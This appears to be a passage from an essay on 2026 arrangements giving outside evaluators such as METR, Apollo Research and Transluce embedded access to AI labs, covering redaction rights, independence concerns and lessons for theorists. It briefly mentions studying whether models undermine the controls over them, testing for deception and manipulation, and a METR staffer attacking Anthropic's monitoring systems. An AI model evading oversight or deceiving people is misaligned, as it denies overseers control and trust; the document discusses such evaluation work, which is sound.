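In 2026, labs began to give some outside assessors much closer access. Early that year, METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR, one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

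In October, Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access" and lets the team publish its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.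 Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they may also tell the public about the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's visit will last six weeks. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

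OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. The pilot's rules cover conversations between assessors and employees and, if clear, could prevent another dispute like the one over Korbak's dealings with METR.

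Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before then, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

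METR's first results from Anthropic suggest that assessors inside a lab can publicly disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold at which Anthropic's policy calls for an early warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table showing which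 important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in the study of four companies earlier in the year, perhaps because that study was about misalignment and touched on fewer trade secrets.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already answered no in September, after Anthropic promised the access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is weak on revocability, the point Gyges stresses, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR's published disagreement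 shows that the arrangement still has some value, but it does not show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

### Whether theorists could work this way

Theorists could use this kind of access to check their assumptions. Suppose a theorist proves that an oversight method works if the supervising model gets at least four updates for each update to the model it supervises, and then finds that a lab gives it only two. The theorem contains no secrets, but the lab may consider that figure confidential. If the lab followed the pattern of METR's assessment, the theorist could publish the theorem and say that the lab does not meet its condition, but other researchers could not check the figure or see how far short the lab falls. A request to delay publication would matter little if the theorem were about distant future systems, but a great deal if the lab planned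 to release the model the following month.

A visit of six weeks or four months is long enough to learn how a lab trains its models, but probably too short to develop a new theory. So theorists could gather facts at the lab and do most of the mathematics at their institute. They would still have to keep the lab's secrets after they returned, and the lab might object if a later paper relied on an assumption that seemed to come from the visit. An institute could limit this problem by sending only one or two people, who would tell their colleagues only whether an assumption was realistic.

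Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An institute that ran most of its agents on Anthropic's unreleased models might not meet this standard.

The institutes also want labs to adopt their methods, but helping a lab do so is a different job from assessing it. A theorist who helped design a lab's oversight system and then judged its safety would be assessing their own work. Resolution could send researchers to help a lab build such a system and leave the assessment to METR or another institute.
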